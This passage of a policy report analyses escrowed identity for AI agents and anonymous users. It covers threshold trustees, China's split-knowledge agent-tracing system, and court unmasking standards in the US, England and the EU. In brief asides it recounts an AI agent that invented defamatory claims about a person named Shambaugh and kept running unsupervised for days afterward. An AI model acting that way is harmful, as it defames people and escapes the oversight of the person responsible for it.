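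Auditors can also use a special key to test whether two tags came from the same user, without asking the committee. In one trial, the software compared every pair among 10,000 tags, about 50 million pairs, in 1.3 seconds and sorted the tags by user almost perfectly. An auditor who can assemble someone's whole payment history this way may be able to work out who they are, much as language models did with people's posts, and the committee's threshold doesn't protect against that. Qiao and colleagues treat the test as a privacy feature because the auditor learns no names from it.

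### The case against an opening route

Kilian and Petrank themselves accepted that adding an escrow agent "almost inevitably reduces" a system's security. In a personhood credential, the loss starts with unlinkability, the credential's central promise. Issuers and services still cannot connect Lena's pseudonyms on their own, but with the help of *t* trustees they can open the ciphertexts from the forum and the ticket seller, find the same handle in both, and name her. Better cryptography cannot remove this power, because the trustees' role is to open pseudonyms.

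Camenisch and Lysyanskaya reply that escrow can be optional. This answers the objection only where services admit people who decline it. A service that wants to be able to trace its users has little reason to admit them, and people planning serious harm would be the most likely to decline.

Dividing the key among several trustees protects well against one corrupt or careless trustee. Suppose each trustee has an independent 5% chance of turning corrupt. With a single trustee, the risk of total exposure is 5%. If opening takes two of three trustees, the risk falls to about 0.7%, and if it takes five of nine, to about one in 30,000. But the chances are not independent if one government can give orders to all nine trustees or one company writes their software. He et al. point out that threshold escrow fails when a single state has power over everyone who holds a share of the key.

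Choosing trustees in several countries makes that kind of capture harder, but it also means that an ordinary fraud case may depend on several legal systems and that trustees can block openings that should happen. Any *n* − *t* + 1 trustees can block an opening by refusing to take part or by losing their shares. With a threshold of five out of nine, five trustees are enough to block it.

A captured quorum can also avoid the public record, because *t* trustees can compute their partial decryptions in a private meeting without logging anything. Mishra and colleagues describe two systems that address part of this problem. PAPR hides the committee's membership from the authority, which must post a public request to reach the members. This makes it hard for an official to pressure trustees quietly, as long as the membership stays secret. A scheme by Kohlweiss and Miers lets users check afterwards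 whether someone traced them.

Old records remain exposed for as long as the ciphertexts exist. Anyone who obtains the trustees' key in ten years can open everything encrypted under it, including posts that were legal when Lena wrote them but that a later government has made illegal. VeilAudit stores its tags on a ledger that nobody can delete them from. Trustees could limit the damage by changing keys every year and destroying old shares once it is too late to bring a legal claim, but users cannot verify that nobody kept a copy.

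Destroying shares would not help if someone broke the encryption itself, because they could then decrypt the handles with only the public key. ElGamal depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may affect this. A hash-based pseudonym would survive such a break, but every stored ciphertext would reveal its owner's handle, and anyone with a copy of the issuer's directory could match the handles to names. A designer starting now should use post-quantum encryption for the handle, even if the rest of the system changes later.

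### The exceptional-access debate

Security researchers have argued for decades about exceptional access, a built-in way for governments to read encrypted messages. The computer scientist Hal Abelson and colleagues set out the case against it in 1997 and again in 2015. He and colleagues consider how far three arguments from that work apply to identity escrow.

One argument against exceptional access is that it creates a concentrated target, since whoever steals the central keys can read everything. Threshold escrow largely answers this objection if the trustees are truly independent, because a thief would have to break into several organisations.

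Another concern is that the extra components make a system too complex to secure. Threshold escrow is especially prone to this problem because it adds joint key generation, a longer proof, one or two committees and a log, and a mistake in any of them could expose people or frame them. He and his colleagues think that dividing knowledge between agencies, as China does, partly avoids this problem.

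The remaining argument is that once a system can reveal names to one government, others will demand the same, including governments that jail people for what they write. Cryptography cannot solve this problem, because the trustees perform the same calculation whether the order comes from a fair court or a corrupt one. He and colleagues concede that their own design does not solve it either.

Kilian and Petrank argued that identity escrow is easier to defend than message escrow. People sending each other messages gain nothing from escrow and will bypass it if they can, whereas a service such as a parking garage wants the escrowed identity and will insist on receiving it. The escrow agent also sees nothing until the garage passes on a ciphertext, which makes mass surveillance harder than if officials could unlock any message they intercepted. This difference is real, but a government that can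 give orders to the escrow agent can usually also order the garage to hand over its ciphertexts.

They also argued that escrow can increase privacy, because a service that has no way to recover a name later will ask for one at the start. Whether escrow increases privacy depends on what the service would otherwise have done. An online marketplace that now copies every seller's driving licence would know much less about its sellers if it accepted an escrowed identity instead. But if a forum has never asked for names, or could have used an untraceable credential, escrow would only give someone a new way to unmask its members.

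## China's two-agency system for tracing AI agents

China has built a system for tracing AI agents that splits records between two government agencies, rather than a key between trustees. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, can match a reference number to a person. The State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, can match the same number to an agent. Services that deal with the agent see neither match, and an investigator needs both to learn whose agent it is.

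Yifan He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". They described the system in July 2026, shortly before its planned launch, and are also its builders and operators. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which co-developed the platform and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for the State Information Center, the national internet registry CNNIC, and the state's register of organisations. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, so readers have to take their description largely on trust. However, they are frank about its weaknesses and raise many of the objections below themselves.

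Companies that sell identity systems for agents usually tie each agent to a sponsor whose name the operator can see. He and colleagues argue that the sponsor's name can stay hidden from every company as long as it can be legally uncovered after something goes wrong. They say that monitoring an agent, rating its reputation and restricting its actions are useful, but that none of these gives an injured person someone to sue.

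### Binding, calling and tracing

Suppose Lena lives in China and has a foreigner's permanent residence card, one of the documents the national identity service accepts. She opens the State Information Center's app, which redirects her to the ministry. The ministry checks her identity and her face, then sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, *R*. It always sends the Center the same *R* for Lena, but would send any other organisation a different number. The Center, which never receives her name, gives her a personal identifier and files it under *R*.

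Lena then installs the Center's connector, a program that runs on her computer, and links her agent through it. The agent keeps a private key. The Center registers the matching public key and issues a credential that ties the key to Lena's identifier. CNNIC gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address, but CNNIC has no record of whose agent it is. To add another agent, Lena repeats only this second stage.

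When the agent asks a ticket seller for seats, it sends a new proof, made from the credential, that it is linked to a verified person. The proof contains neither *R* nor Lena's personal identifier. The seller checks the proof and keeps it with its record of the request. A seller can also admit agents without a proof, because no law requires anyone to link their agents.

Now suppose the agent defrauds the seller, who reports its address to the authorities. An investigator orders the Center to hand over the reference number for that agent, then orders the ministry to say who the number belongs to. If *L* is the Center's table and *M* is the ministry's, the trace consists of two look-ups:

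*L*(agent) = *R*, then *M*(*R*) = Lena.

| Step | Ministry of Public Security | State Information Center | Ticket seller | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Lena's name and *R* | *R*, and that it belongs to a real person | Nothing | Nothing |
| Linking the agent | Nothing about the agent | *R*, Lena's identifier, the agent's key and address | Nothing | Nothing |
| Call to the seller | Nothing about the call | What it already held | The agent's address, its request, and that a verified person is behind it | Nothing |
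| First order | Nothing yet | Which agent is under investigation | What it already held | The agent and *R* |
| Second order | That someone wants the name behind *R* | Nothing further | What it already held | The agent, *R* and Lena's name |

This arrangement protects well against a leak or a corrupt employee at one agency, because neither the Center's database of agents nor the ministry's database of names is enough on its own to link an agent to a name. But *R* is permanent, so someone could still match a copy of one database stolen this year with a copy of the other stolen ten years later.

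The system is much worse than a personhood credential at counting people. If Lena sends fifty agents, the seller sees fifty addresses and cannot tell that they belong to one person. Only the Center can see that the agents share *R*. Each agent can therefore buy two seats, and if the seller bans one agent, Lena can link another.

The design also gives up some of the privacy of separate pseudonyms, because an agent has the same address everywhere and services can pool their records to build a profile of it. He and colleagues accept that the profile may reveal the principal, for instance if an agent books all of one household's appointments. They add that this does not expose the principal's other agents, because the proofs don't show services which agents share a principal.

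### The network identity rules of 2025

The ministry's half of the system is a service originally meant for people. It issues a "network number", a string of letters and digits that represents a person's identity without stating it, and a "network certificate" that carries the number. Users can present these instead of an identity document when the law requires a website to check their real identities. Six government departments released the rules for the service in May 2025, as Wang (2025) reported in *New measure to ensure online safety*, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

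The ministry's Chinese text, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), makes the number voluntary and gives users some protection against companies. A platform that joins the scheme may not demand further identity details from someone who has passed the check, unless another law requires them or the user agrees. The platform must offer the same service to people who prove their identity in another way. If it has no legal need to keep identity-document details, the ministry's service sends it only the result of the check.

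Platforms with a legal need for those details can obtain them with the user's consent, so He and colleagues are wrong to write that the service can return names only to specially authorised government agencies. Their own system uses the mode that withholds the name. The rules also do not mention a different reference number for each organisation. That protection comes from the ministry's design of its service, which it could presumably change without changing the rules.

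For tracing, the exceptions matter more than the general protections. The service needs a person's separate consent before it shares their data or uses it for anything except identity checks, but other laws and administrative regulations can override this. The service does not have to tell people how it uses their data when the law requires secrecy. The rules include no court-order procedure and do not require a judge to approve a disclosure, so any due process in the two-agency system must come from elsewhere in Chinese law. The ministry also supervises the service it runs, because it shares responsibility for enforcing the rules with the internet regulator.

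South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme* describes RealDID, an earlier Chinese project that was also meant to keep people's names from companies. People would log in to websites without giving a phone number, and only the government would hold their identifying information.

### Limits that the builders concede

He et al. say the main limitation of their system is the state's power over both agencies. The Center is supposed to release a reference number only on a valid legal order, and the ministry is supposed to name a person only on a second such order. Officials are expected to follow these rules, but the software does not enforce them, and He et al. describe the gate as "policy-conditional, not technically enforced".

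The separation is weaker still when the police conduct the trace. He and colleagues allow law-enforcement authorities as well as judicial ones to make the two orders. The police belong to the ministry that holds the names, so the State Information Center is the only outside body they have to approach.

A government could also trace everybody at once by matching the two agencies' tables on *R*, which is a routine database task even with a million rows in each. The software would not prevent this if the law allowed it or officials ignored the law.

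Lena would not be told about a trace. According to He and colleagues, only the investigating authority could notify her, because each agency handles just a reference number. That argument holds for the Center, which doesn't know who she is, but it is less convincing for the ministry, which has looked up her name and could notify her after the investigation.

No single body can audit a whole trace. The Center may log which agent's number it released and on what authority, and the ministry may log which number it looked up. He and colleagues argue that stronger auditing conflicts with stronger privacy, because anyone who combined the logs to follow a trace could link the agent to a person's name. The conflict looks smaller than they suggest. An auditor could receive only the reference numbers, dates and case numbers from both logs, and check that each look-up had a matching legal order without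 seeing anyone's name. He and colleagues propose an oversight body that could demand and compare both logs, a reform they say the system still needs.

Officials can also disable a person's agents without learning who the person is. An authorised government agency sends the Center a formal request, the Center revokes the credentials filed under *R*, and any service that requires proofs rejects the agents' next calls. This partly makes up for the fact that services cannot ban a principal. But He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may make requests, whether a block applies to existing agents or only to new ones, whether anyone will publish figures, or how someone could appeal. People would need a way to appeal if most shops and banks came to require the proof, because a block could then shut them out of much of the economy.

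A single identity check covers any number of agents, which makes a straw principal more useful to whoever recruits one. Attempts to trace an act to a particular agent can also fail. Sub-agents that run through the same connector use their parent's key, so the records cannot show which of them acted. If an agent does harm on a website that does not request proofs, there may be no signed record to start a trace from.

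The victim cannot start a trace alone. He et al. defend this restriction by arguing that if private victims could start traces, so could companies trying to identify the people behind agents. A defrauded seller might well persuade the police to act, but Shambaugh, who did not think the post about him was libellous, would probably have had a harder time.

He and colleagues raise the harshest criticism themselves, that the design could amount to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that linking an agent is voluntary, that companies never receive names, and that neither agency can trace anyone alone, but they do not claim that this refutes the criticism. Their defence depends on the authority that runs traces being credibly constrained.

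### A test for when escrow is defensible

To determine when that condition is met, He and colleagues borrow the proportionality test from constitutional law. A court applying it asks whether a measure that limits a right has a proper purpose and can achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and whether the benefit justifies the limit on the right. They use these questions to compare three arrangements: people control their own credentials, as in the European wallet; the state holds names in escrow; or several parties must combine cryptographic keys.

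The choice between escrow and user-controlled credentials depends first on whether companies or the state are the greater threat to the person behind the agent. Escrow is better if the threat is mainly from companies, because it keeps names from them without relying on the user to refuse each request. If the state is the greater threat, people should control their own credentials, because escrow gives the state the power to identify them.

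Escrow is also easier to justify where an agent's actions, such as fraud or breach of contract, have legal consequences than where they have none. If nobody can show that the courts credibly constrain whoever conducts traces, He and colleagues advise "do not deploy escrow here", even where companies are the greater threat.

Suppose Lena's agent buys tickets in a country where platforms sell customer data and judges regularly reject weak police requests. Escrow passes the test fairly easily. If the same agent distributes opposition leaflets in a country where no court restrains the police, escrow fails on both counts.

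He and colleagues also infer from the test that a country with strong courts should refuse to trace an agent for a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's standards of due process. They expect agents' identity systems to split between these two groups of countries. Future agreements between countries on recognising each other's agent IDs will show whether they are right.

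The test is useful because it makes people say which threat they are worried about. It also raises a problem for its inventors, who concede that a design with threshold cryptography would resist abuse better than theirs. This suggests that a less intrusive measure was available. They reply that it would have meant re-engineering the ministry's national service. That is only partly convincing, because the Center could encrypt its stored reference numbers to several trustees without changing anything at the ministry. Their stronger reply is that the state would probably appoint those trustees too.

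He and colleagues do not say whether China passes. They confirm that the state can lawfully compel both agencies, but leave open whether Chinese courts constrain the tracing authority and whether companies or the state are the greater threat there. They write that a verdict needs a legal analysis beyond their expertise, and that either answer would turn their case study into advocacy. That limit is defensible for a technical paper, but it is also convenient, since most of them work for Chinese state bodies and could hardly have published a negative verdict.

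The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2025) criticised the rules for the underlying identity service while they were still a draft. It reported that more than 80 apps, including WeChat and the shopping site Taobao, began trials within days of the draft's release. The draft quickly drew criticism inside China, including from a law professor at Tsinghua University, and that criticism was then censored. ARTICLE 19 described registration as a requirement for internet users, but the final rules make it voluntary and protect people who use other methods. A voluntary scheme can still become hard to avoid if the largest platforms adopt it at once.

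He and colleagues write that escrow is only as credible as the institutions overseeing it, and they call for independent oversight and published tracing statistics. The censorship makes such oversight difficult because people cannot safely criticise the system in public. The 2025 rules also lack any court procedure, so the evidence suggests that China fails the test's third condition, although a full answer would need a study of how Chinese courts and police handle tracing orders.

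The system could still give many people in China more privacy from companies. Real-name rules already require users to identify themselves to many services there, and a service that receives only a proof has no name to leak or sell. This would help people who worry mainly about fraud or data brokers, but it would do little for dissidents.

### Launch plans and the separate agent codes

He and colleagues planned to open the system to the public in the third quarter of 2026. By early December, neither the agencies nor Red Date appeared to have announced an opening, and no count of traces appeared to be public. The launch may be late, or the system may have opened quietly or only to selected users.

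Other Chinese agent IDs appeared in those months, and news reports about them are easy to mistake for reports of the launch. On 26 June the market regulator released the GB/Z 185-2026 standards, which Cao (2026) describes in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. The standards are non-binding guidance, meant mainly to let agents from different companies find and work with one another. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting, working with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, according to 马 in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*.

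One of the standards covers identity codes for agents. Organisers at a ceremony in Beijing announced that agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 of these codes, according to a July report by the state broadcaster, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (王 and 夏, 2026). Each code is unique and traceable to an agent, like a serial number. Neither this report nor Cao's mentions the ministry's identity service or the State Information Center, so the codes are not evidence that anyone has used split-knowledge binding.

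The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs another network that registers agents, checks their identities and looks up their addresses. Its first centre was in Beijing. It began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, which six applications joined, according to the local newspaper's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). By 9 October it was inviting companies, universities and developers to apply, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. Chinese services that want to know whom they are dealing with may soon be able to choose from several kinds of agent ID. The number of people who link their agents through the two-agency system will depend partly on which kind services require.

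He and colleagues have promised to publish figures for their own system after launch, including the number of agents and principals and how often anyone has used the tracing route, along with at least one candid account of a failure. They set no deadline, and warn that because some figures are government data, those may appear only as a range or not at all. They also promise not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could mean that the system deters misuse, is too new, or has hardly any members.

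A count of traces would be more informative if it came with the number of requests refused, the kinds of offence involved, and how many came from the police without a judge's approval. Ten traces in a year could all be of fraud suspects or all be of government critics. Since officials can disable agents without tracing anyone, they would also need to publish how often they do this.

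## When courts and officials order a name disclosed

Courts identified anonymous posters long before anyone proposed personhood credentials. They do it by ordering companies to hand over ordinary records, most of which still exist when a poster uses an untraceable credential.

### Suing someone without a name

In the United States, a claimant who doesn't know who wrote a post can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for early access to evidence. A subpoena to the platform may produce a real name, but often produces only an email address and the IP addresses the account used. The claimant then looks up which internet provider controls an IP address and subpoenas that provider for the name of the subscriber who had it at the time.

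Chief Justice Steele (2005), in *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill*, describes a case from Smyrna, a small town in Delaware. In September 2004, someone using the name "Proud Citizen" wrote on a local blog that Patrick Cahill, a councilman, showed "an obvious mental deterioration", and the next day called him paranoid. Cahill and his wife sued. They got the poster's IP address from the blog's owner, found that it belonged to Comcast, and obtained a court order for the subscriber's name. Federal law requires cable companies to notify subscribers before disclosing their names, so Comcast told Proud Citizen, who went to court to block the order. The state's Supreme Court ruled 11 months after the Cahills sued.

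Steele could assume that an IP address belonged to one subscriber at a time. Many providers now put a large number of customers behind one address, so a claimant may also need the exact time and a port number, which the platform may not have logged. Many providers also delete their address records within months. Unless the claimant asks the provider early to preserve them, they may be gone by the time a court orders disclosure.

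### McIntyre's leaflets

American judges don't grant these requests automatically, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. The main precedent is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1995. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets about a local ballot issue in Ohio, some of them unsigned, and kept doing so after learning that state law required a name. Ohio fined her $100, according to a summary by the FEC, the federal election regulator. The Court overturned the fine and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". The justices objected to the law's breadth, because it applied to true leaflets as well as misleading ones, and to individuals acting alone as well as candidates.

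McIntyre had not defamed anyone, and the First Amendment does not protect defamation. A poster's right to stay anonymous therefore depends largely on whether the post was unlawful. Courts normally decide that at the end of a case, with the defendant present, but a judge must rule on an unmasking request before then.

### The four steps in Dendrite

The New Jersey Superior Court (2001) gave an influential answer in *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3*. Dendrite, which sold services to drug companies, sued over posts on a Yahoo message board. One poster, "xxplrr", had written that the company was changing its accounting to boost earnings and that its president was trying and failing to sell the company. The appeal judges told trial courts to proceed in four steps.

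1. The claimant tries to notify the poster, including with a message on the board where the post appeared, and allows time for a reply.
2. The claimant identifies the exact statements that are supposed to be unlawful.
3. The claimant shows that the claim could survive a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a legal claim. The claimant must also produce evidence for each element of the claim.
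4. The judge weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the evidence and the claimant's need for the name.

Dendrite failed at the third step. The judges accepted that its complaint would have survived an ordinary motion to dismiss, but the company had no good evidence of harm. It blamed the posts for movements in its share price, yet the price rose on five of the days after a post and fell on three. A vice-president said that the posts "may" make it harder to hire and keep staff, but gave no example. xxplrr stayed anonymous, although the trial judge had let Dendrite pursue the names of two other posters.

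The evidence requirement matters most for speech. In a later New Jersey case about an intrusion into a hospital's computers, the appeal court modified the test because the anonymous defendants were accused of hacking rather than posting comments, according to Herrick's *New Jersey Appellate Division Issues Key Decision in Case Where Plaintiffs Sought*. It may therefore be easier to get the name of the person behind an agent that broke into your systems than one that insulted you.

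### Cahill's shorter test

The trial judge in Cahill had required much less: the claim had to be made in good faith, and the information sought had to be directly relevant to it and unavailable from any other source. Steele and his colleagues thought this test far too easy to satisfy. They also rejected the motion-to-dismiss standard, because it requires Delaware judges to let even "silly or trivial" libel claims proceed if the complaint gives fair notice of what it alleges.

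The court chose the standard for summary judgment, the procedure by which a judge ends a case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. A claimant must produce enough evidence to survive that procedure before learning the poster's name. The court kept Dendrite's notice requirement but dropped the requirement to quote the offending words and the separate balancing step. Steele reasoned that a claimant with evidence will quote the words anyway, and that "the summary judgment test is itself the balance".

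A public figure suing for libel in Delaware has to prove six things:

- the statement was defamatory,
- it concerned the claimant,
- the defendant published it,
- a third party would understand it as defamatory,
- it was false, and
- the defendant acted with "actual malice", meaning that they knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

The court excused claimants from proving malice at the unmasking stage because it is very hard to show what an unknown person was thinking. It still ordered Cahill's case dismissed. Steele wrote that readers treat blogs and chat rooms mainly as places for opinion.

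### Both tests applied to an agent's post

Suppose Lena asks her agent to review a charity concert. The agent writes on an American forum, under her pseudonym 7f3a, that the violinist Marcus Bell plays like a beginner and that he kept the $12,000 the audience had donated. Bell sues the unnamed poster as "John Doe". He files a copy of the post, a bank record showing that he passed on the full $12,000, and a statement from a festival organiser who read the post and cancelled his $4,000 booking.

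The remark about his playing is an opinion, so neither test would help him with it. The remark about the money is a factual claim that he can disprove, so he meets Dendrite's third step and satisfies Cahill. The balance in Dendrite's fourth step probably favours him too, since he has strong evidence and cannot serve a lawsuit on a pseudonym.

Without the organiser's statement, the two courts might disagree. Dendrite lost because it lacked evidence that anyone had been harmed, and Bell could lose in New Jersey for the same reason. Delaware lets a libel claimant recover damages without proving harm, so Bell's claim would survive there.

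The notice requirement is harder to meet when the account holder uses an agent. Bell can post his message in the right thread, but Lena may not see it if only the agent reads that thread and doesn't tell her. MJ Rathbun, for example, kept running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh with very little supervision. If the forum has another way to contact the account holder, a judge could ask it to do so.

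Bell could also argue that Lena has no free-speech interest in a sentence she neither wrote nor read. Lena could reply that she chose to publish reviews this way, and that naming her would link her to everything else she has posted as 7f3a, including posts about her health or her employer. The second point seems stronger, since an order about one post would attach her name to years of others.

Bell may not win even once he has Lena's name. If he counts as a public figure, he will now have to prove malice, which Cahill did not require him to do to get her name. That could be difficult, because Lena may never have seen the post.

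Shambaugh's case looks more like Cahill's than Bell's. Accusations of prejudice and insecurity are mostly opinion, as "paranoid" was. The details the agent invented might have supported a claim, but Shambaugh would have needed to show that they were defamatory as well as false.

### Norwich Pharmacal orders in England

English courts first consider the duties of the company that holds the information. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1974), a drug company knew that someone was importing a chemical in breach of its patent, and the customs authorities knew the importer's identity. The House of Lords held that anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, has a duty to help the victim by identifying the wrongdoer.

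A claimant today has to show that there was arguably a wrong, that they need the order to take action, and that the respondent was mixed up in the wrong and probably has the information. The judge then decides whether disclosure is proportionate. In *Sheffield Wednesday v Hargreaves* (2007), a football club and its directors wanted the names of fans who had criticised them on a message board. The judge ordered disclosure for the more serious allegations and refused it for posts that were trivial or obviously jokes. He reached much the same result as Dendrite's fourth step would, but through different legal reasoning.

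An arguable case is easier for a claimant to show than evidence on each element. But the Defamation Act 2013 allows a claim only where a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to reputation, so Bell's cancelled booking would matter in England too. He would normally have to pay the forum's costs of complying, then try to recover them from Lena. English law has no fixed equivalent of the notice on the message board.

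The 2013 Act also gives websites a reason to resolve complaints without a judge. A website can defend itself against a libel claim over a user's post if it follows a set procedure when someone complains. It forwards the complaint to the poster, who can accept removal or give the website a name and postal address. The poster can still refuse to have these details shared with the complainant, who then needs a court order to get them. A forum that knows its users only by pseudonyms can follow this procedure. If an agent ignores the complaint, the forum will remove its post, which may be all Bell wants.

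Since October 2022, court rules have expressly allowed claimants to seek this kind of information from respondents outside England and Wales for use in an English case. A foreign company may not comply, even if the judge permits the request.

### Two kinds of disclosure in EU law

EU law leaves most civil unmasking to national courts. It regulates unmasking by public authorities more closely, but the Court of Justice loosened its earlier limits on them with its April 2024 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21).

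The case concerned France's system for deterring illegal file-sharing. Copyright owners collect IP addresses from file-sharing networks and send them to a public authority, which asks access providers for the subscribers' names. The authority sends a warning, then a second one, and can refer persistent cases to prosecutors. Campaigners argued that the authority should need a court's approval for each request. The Court had previously allowed states to require general retention of IP addresses only for matters such as serious crime and national security.

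It now held that a state may require providers to keep the addresses to fight ordinary offences too, if the providers store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can build a picture of a person's private life. The authority may then match an address to a name without prior review. A court or independent body must review the case before officials link that name for a third time to a file showing what the person shared, and software cannot carry out this review alone. An outside body must also check the whole system regularly.

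The judges treated disclosing the name behind an IP address as a fairly minor intrusion. That is reasonable when the name is linked to one downloaded film, but less so when it is linked to a pseudonym. Linking Lena to 7f3a reveals her opinions, so such a request seems to need stricter control under the ruling's logic.

The e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 and covers criminal cases. An authority in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Prosecutors can approve orders for subscriber details, or for data needed solely to identify a user, for any offence. Orders for content and most other traffic data require a judge's approval and, as a rule, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

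The regulation also lets the provider's home state object to many orders for content and traffic data, on grounds that include press freedom. This check does not cover orders that only seek to identify someone. Unmasking is therefore the easiest cross-border request, even though a name may be all that an official wants from a critic's account. The provider can itself raise concerns about free expression, but a small forum may lack a lawyer who knows to do so. Bell could not use the regulation, because it is not open to private claimants.

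### Homeland Security's subpoenas

US agencies can issue some subpoenas without a judge's approval. If a company refuses to comply, it isn't violating a court order, and the agency has to go to court to enforce the subpoena. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, advises recipients that the gag orders printed in subpoenas from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) are also not binding.

ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), used these subpoenas in 2025 and 2026 to look for people who criticised or tracked immigration enforcement. In October 2025 a man in Pennsylvania emailed a DHS lawyer to urge "common sense and decency" in an asylum case. Four hours later the department sent Google a subpoena for his data, according to ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Doe v. DHS* (2025). Some weeks later, two agents and a police officer questioned him at his home. Google said it had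 resisted the demand, according to Straight Arrow News' *How DHS is using a controversial legal tool to target critics*, so the agents may have found his address some other way. DHS withdrew the subpoena in February 2026, after he challenged it. He had no assurance that other demands weren't outstanding, according to the notice ending his case, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* (2026).

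The department's spokesperson defended it by citing its "broad administrative subpoena authority". DHS relied on two statutes in particular, one that lets immigration officers demand documents "material and relevant to the enforcement of" immigration law (The Intercept, 2025) and one that concerns customs investigations into merchandise. DHS used the customs statute to seek the people behind MontCo Community Watch, which posted sightings of immigration agents in a Pennsylvania county, and cited a tip that the account had led to agents being stalked. Officers' safety is a legitimate concern, and at least one of the other accounts had posted an officer's publicly available address. But the customs statute doesn't authorize DHS to investigate threats, and the MontCo summonses mentioned no crime or customs violation.

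*A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) collects the known cases since early 2025 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Seven of its 15 entries involve demands based on the customs statute. DHS withdrew its demands in ten cases, mostly after a user went to court or a company objected. Google had objected in another, and one was still before a court. In the other three, Google handed over data on an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, PayPal on a racial justice group, and T-Mobile on a journalist and others. T-Mobile complied on the day the summons was issued.

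These proportions are a poor guide to what usually happens, because a subpoena tends to become public only when someone fights it. Former officials and experts estimate that DHS issues thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of administrative subpoenas a year to recipients of every kind. The tracking project reports that hundreds of recent ones went to technology companies.

Stephen Loney, a lawyer at the ACLU of Pennsylvania, said that DHS and ICE had "cut and run" whenever his side asked a court to block a subpoena. According to the ACLU of D.C., DHS withdrew the subpoenas in three earlier cases before a judge could decide whether they were legal, which left it free to issue more. The withdrawals suggest that the department doubted it would win.

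### The move to grand juries

Prosecutors have since turned to grand juries, panels of citizens that investigate possible crimes in secret. Prosecutors can issue a grand jury's subpoenas without a judge's prior approval, and a court can punish a company for ignoring one. In spring 2026, a subpoena ordered Reddit to appear before a grand jury in Washington in an attempt to identify a critic of ICE, The Intercept (2026) reported. The Civil Liberties Defense Center (2026), which had already defeated an administrative summons to Reddit, asked a court to quash the subpoena. In two cases on Trujillo's list, a grand jury subpoena likewise replaced a summons that DHS had withdrawn.

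In November the ACLU brought a class action on behalf of four anonymous users of Bluesky, X and Meta's platforms. The suit alleges that prosecutors are running a bad-faith inquiry, which prosecutors call "Investigation 18", to identify dissenters and pass their details to ICE (ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026)). *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the ACLU has counted at least 35 subpoenas seeking to identify such critics. One of the four users had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting. Prosecutors could present that as a threat, though American courts usually protect such heated political language. Another, a student, had sworn at the president and the agencies.

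The government has until 14 December to answer, and Chief Judge James Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). Other challenges are under seal, so outsiders can't tell how many names prosecutors already have. Trujillo (2026), in *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users*, describes one sealed challenge in which the ACLU, the EFF and trade groups filed a supporting brief in October.

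### How often companies comply

Google received 28,622 subpoenas in the first half of 2025 and Meta received 14,520, according to EFF's *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026). These totals combine civil, criminal and administrative subpoenas. In recent years both companies have reported producing at least some data for roughly four in five US government requests or more. That rate also covers warrants and court orders, and it does not show how often they complied with requests aimed at critics.

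Reddit, apparently the only platform that counts DHS subpoenas separately, received 21 in the second half of 2025. It objected to three, which sought information about 11 accounts that had criticised ICE, and DHS withdrew all three. Reddit described most of the others as routine.

A company may object to a demand without challenging it in court. In September 2025 Meta told ICE that the agency lacked the legal authority to demand the MontCo records, as the EFF learned through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Meta nevertheless told the account holder in October that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. The account holder did so with the ACLU's help. Someone who missed the message, or couldn't find a lawyer in time, would have lost their anonymity because of a demand that Meta had called unauthorised. In 2017, by contrast, Twitter sued over a summons for an account critical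 of immigration policy, and DHS withdrew the summons the next day.

Private claimants may also want a name more than a judgment. Steele wrote that there was reason to believe many libel claimants sue merely to unmask their critics, after which they can "simply seek revenge or retribution". He relied on an article by the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky rather than a count of cases, and reliable figures are scarce. In American file-sharing suits, copyright owners often settle or drop a case soon after learning the subscriber's name. This gives the claim some support, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because a claimant may drop a case when the defendant has apologised or has no money.

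### What each record-holder could hand over

The recipient of a disclosure order can hand over only the information it has. The table assumes that Lena opened her forum account with a personhood credential, and compares a system that has no built-in way to reveal the person behind a credential with one in which trustees can decrypt her identity handle.

| Recipient of the order | No opening route | With an opening route |
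|---|---|---|
| Platform | Posts, pseudonym, IP addresses, login times, and any email, phone or payment details it collected | The same, plus the encrypted handle stored with the pseudonym |
| Issuer | Enrolment records, possibly with names, but no way to match them to the pseudonym | The name filed under a handle, once the trustees have recovered it |
| Access provider | The subscriber's name and address, if it still has the logs | The same |
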